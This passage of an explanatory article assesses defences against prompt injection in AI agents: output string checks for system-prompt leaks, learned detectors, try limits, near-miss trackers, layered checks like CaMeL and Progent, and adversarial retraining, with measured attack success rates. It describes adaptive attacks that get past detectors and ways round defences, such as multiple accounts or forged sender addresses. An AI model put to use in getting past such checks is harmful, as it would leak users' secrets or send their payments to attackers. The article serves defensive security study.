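| Everything except the output check | None in 500, but minor leaks |
| Output check alone | None in 500, and no minor leaks |
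| Everything | None in 500, and no minor leaks |

The output check is ordinary code that blocks any reply containing text from the standing instructions. In further runs totalling at least 15,000 attacks, no configuration with this check leaked anything. Because the check only compares strings, attackers can't persuade it to let a token through, as they might persuade a language model.

The perfect score is less impressive given how Deep and colleagues measured leaks. Their scoring program searched each reply for the secrets, the chatbot's name and runs of at least seven words from the instructions. The output check blocked replies containing much the same strings, so it could hardly have failed this test. If the chatbot had paraphrased its instructions or spelled out a token in code, the reply would have passed the check and the scoring program would have recorded no leak. Deep and colleagues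 acknowledge that exact matching misses such replies, and suggest adding a second model to look for them, which would bring back a learned detector.

The test also covered only secret leakage. An organisation can list its access tokens and search for them by string matching, but Maria's office has no list of every sentence that a rival shouldn't read. String matching also couldn't distinguish a payment to the supplier from a payment to a fraudster.

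Still, the comparison shows how misleading a short test can be. After 25 rounds, the configuration with security rules at both ends had leaked in only 0.4% of attacks, and nothing worse than a fragment of its instructions, but by round 277 it had leaked the secrets.

### Can a learned detector be a security boundary?

A security boundary is a check that other parts of a system can rely on completely, whatever an attacker sends. File permissions are meant to work this way. The argument that no learned detector can do so has three premises:

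1. Every learned detector makes mistakes on some inputs.
2. Attackers can search for those inputs.
3. One success is enough for the attacker.

If all three hold, an attacker who keeps trying will eventually get through, and a low average error rate only delays this.

The first premise is the best supported. In *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents*, Narisetty, Kore and colleagues (2026) trace it to language models' lack of any reliable separation between instructions and data. They conclude that detectors and training offer "no guarantee", which is a weaker claim than saying they always fail. Buckley and Schroeder de Witt's proof about runs with identical text also supports the premise, with a different argument.

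Ordinary checks can also be wrong, because an administrator can mislabel a tool or grant a permission too widely. But an attacker can't change a label by rewording an email, and once someone finds a wrong label, they can correct it without affecting any others. A detector's mistakes are spread over more possible texts than anyone could list.

The second premise needs more support than the first, because a detector may make mistakes that are too hard to find. Modern encryption is secure in a similar way, because breaking it would take more computation than anyone has. Nasr and colleagues accept that a defence could in principle work like this, but not if a cluster of ordinary machines can defeat it in a day. The searches that defeated most detectors needed far less computation than that. Gemini 4 Argon resisted attack in 66 scenarios, but no one knows whether those scenarios contain no working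 injection or whether 320 tries were too few to find one.

How far the third premise holds depends on the agent's permissions. A single forwarded quotation can't be recalled, and a single payment may be impossible to recover. If an agent can only read a calendar and draft replies for Maria to send, one successful attack gains the attacker much less.

Defenders' four main replies are to limit the attacker's tries, treat failed tries as a warning, add more layers, and retrain the detector. The first two directly challenge the second premise, and the last two try to make the mistakes rarer.

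### Limiting the number of tries

Results for Claude Opus 4.5, an older Anthropic model, show how much the number of tries matters. Narisetty and colleagues cite a test by the security company Gray Swan of indirect injections in coding work. The last column, which is not from the test, shows what would happen if every try had an independent 4.7% chance, using 1 − (1 − 0.047)^k for k tries:

| Tries | Measured success rate | If tries were independent |
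|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.7% | 4.7% |
| 10 | 33.6% | 38% |
| 100 | 63.0% | 99% |

After 100 tries, no attack had succeeded in over a third of the cases, probably because some cases are much harder to attack than others. The measured rates thus climb more slowly than Narisetty and colleagues suggest when they write that the chance of failure "climbs toward certainty under repetition". Limiting attackers to ten tries would have roughly halved the success rate at 100 tries, and limiting them to one would have cut it by more than nine-tenths.

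The limit is hard to enforce. Anyone can download ProtectAI's classifier and practise on it without emailing Maria's office, or open an account with a commercial agent and attack their own inbox. Practice helps less when the target differs from the copy, as the low success of carried-over attacks on recent models suggests, but customers of the same product often have nearly identical set-ups. A limit per sender or per account does little against someone who can open a hundred accounts. Limits work best for an organisation with an unusual set-up that outsiders can't reproduce, but even there, AutoDojo's six rounds were enough to do damage.

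### Using failed tries as a warning

A failed attack can give the attacker away, as David C of the National Cyber Security Centre pointed out. Suppose each try succeeds with probability p, and each failure leads the defender to shut the attacker out with probability d. The attacker either succeeds at once, or fails unnoticed and starts again, so the chance P of ever succeeding satisfies

P = p + (1 − p)(1 − d)P

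which gives

P = p / (p + d − pd)

If each attempt has a p = 5% chance of success and the defender never responds to failures, the attacker's chance of eventually succeeding, P, is 100%. If the defender acts on one failure in five, P falls to 21%, and if the defender acts on half of them, it falls to about 10%. A persistent attacker therefore does not always win, because each failure may lead the defender to act. These figures assume that p stays constant, but an attacker who learns from each failure will do better.

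Munirathinam has built a tracker that works on near misses, which are messages that score just below the alarm threshold. For each sender, it keeps a running average

m_t = αx_t + (1 − α)m_(t−1)

where x_t is 1 if the latest message was a near miss and 0 if it wasn't, and α sets how quickly old messages lose weight. With α = 0.2, ten near misses in a row raise the average from 0 to 0.89. Once the average passes a set level, the detector lowers its threshold for that sender until a quiet period has passed. In a scripted check with a threshold of 0.70, ten messages scoring 0.65 got through, and then one scoring 0.63 from the same sender did not.

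In the same check, a message scoring 0.63 from a different sender passed as usual. This is fair to the second sender, but it lets an attacker start afresh with a new address. The tracker also can't detect an attacker practising on a private copy. An attacker could even make the tracker treat a real supplier as suspicious by forging the supplier's address and sending a series of borderline messages. An alarm helps only if someone acts on it, as OpenAI learned from the break-in at Hugging Face.

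### Adding layers

A second detector helps only if it catches attacks that the first one misses, but it adds false alarms either way. If two detectors each independently flag 5% of harmless emails, together they will flag nearly 10%.

An adaptive attacker needs only one text that every layer misses, so whether the detectors' misses overlap at all matters more than how much they overlap on average. Detectors trained on similar examples probably miss many of the same texts. Nasr and colleagues report that their attacks still got through when they combined several detectors, and conclude that stacking does not solve the problem. Layers can still limit the damage. In the test by Deep and colleagues, five defences that had each leaked the secrets on their own leaked only fragments of the instructions when combined, in 23 of 5,000 attacks.

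A layer helps more if it fails for different reasons than the other layers. In Progent, a language model writes rules about which tools and arguments the task allows, and ordinary code checks each tool call against them. Narisetty and colleagues tested it on AgentDojo with Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model. Progent reduced the success rate of fixed attacks from 25.8% to 4.2%, and an attack adapted to it did no better, at 2.6%. They call this a single small data point because they tried only one adaptive template on a weak model.

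AutoDojo's results are consistent with this. Its attacks more than doubled the success rate against DRIFT, which uses a language model to judge whether an instruction conflicts with the user's task, although the rate stayed at or below 9.0%. CaMeL and ROPE track the flow of information and have no such judge, so new wording can't mislead them in this way if their policies are right. CaMeL protected best overall, but it also reduced the completion of harmless tasks the most on four of the five models. Layering therefore answers the argument if one layer is a check like CaMeL's or ROPE's, but that check is then the security boundary, and the detectors' role is to reduce the number of attacks that reach it.

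### Retraining on the attacks that worked

A defender can also collect successful attacks and train a model on them to resist injections. Two of the 12 defences that Nasr and colleagues broke were models trained this way. Fixed attacks succeeded 2% of the time against one of them, MetaSecAlign, but the adaptive search raised that rate to 96%.

More attacks don't necessarily make better training material. For *PIPETTE*, He and colleagues used two published attack programs to collect injections that worked on Qwen3-4B, a small open model, and retrained the model on each collection. PISmith found 7,132 injections and RL-Hammer found 4,282, but the model trained on PISmith's collection was easier to hijack. Under the strongest of three new attacks, it failed in 47.5% of tasks, compared with 27.5% for the model trained on RL-Hammer's.

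Zorz (2026), in *Your AI red team may be finding the same prompt injection*, points out that the gap is 19 tasks against 11, out of 40 the researchers chose because simple attacks already worked on them. A gap of eight tasks could partly be luck, though the larger collection also did worse in two of the other three set-ups. Zorz and colleagues attribute the gap partly to repetition. Once an attack program finds a method that works, it tends to reuse it in new words, so the model learns to resist the same method thousands of times.

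Their own system, PIPETTE, rewards the attack program for finding new methods. After training on these more varied attacks, three models failed in 0–10% of the same 40 tasks when attackers had around 250 tries each. Qwen3-4B also completed 65% of harmless tasks, up from 62%, so the training hadn't simply made it overcautious.

OpenAI does something similar on a much larger scale, training an attacking model and several defending models against one another so that each side learns from the other's improvements (Wallace, Choquette-Choo and colleagues, 2026, *GPT-Red*). Wallace and colleagues argue that a model trained on a fixed set of attacks soon overfits, learning those attacks but staying vulnerable to others. GPT-Red found working attacks against every GPT-5 model up to GPT-5.5, and OpenAI used it to train GPT-5.6, the company's most robust model at the time. Wallace and colleagues still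 describe robustness as "far from solved".

These gains are in the models that run agents, and a separate detector may benefit less. DataSentinel's developers had also trained it against an attacker, but it still failed every time once Nasr and colleagues adapted their attacks to it. Such training prepares a detector for attackers like the one it trained against. Gemini 4 Argon held out for 150 tries in all 100 scenarios when each of three weaker Gemini models attacked it, but in only 87 when another copy of Gemini 4 Argon did.
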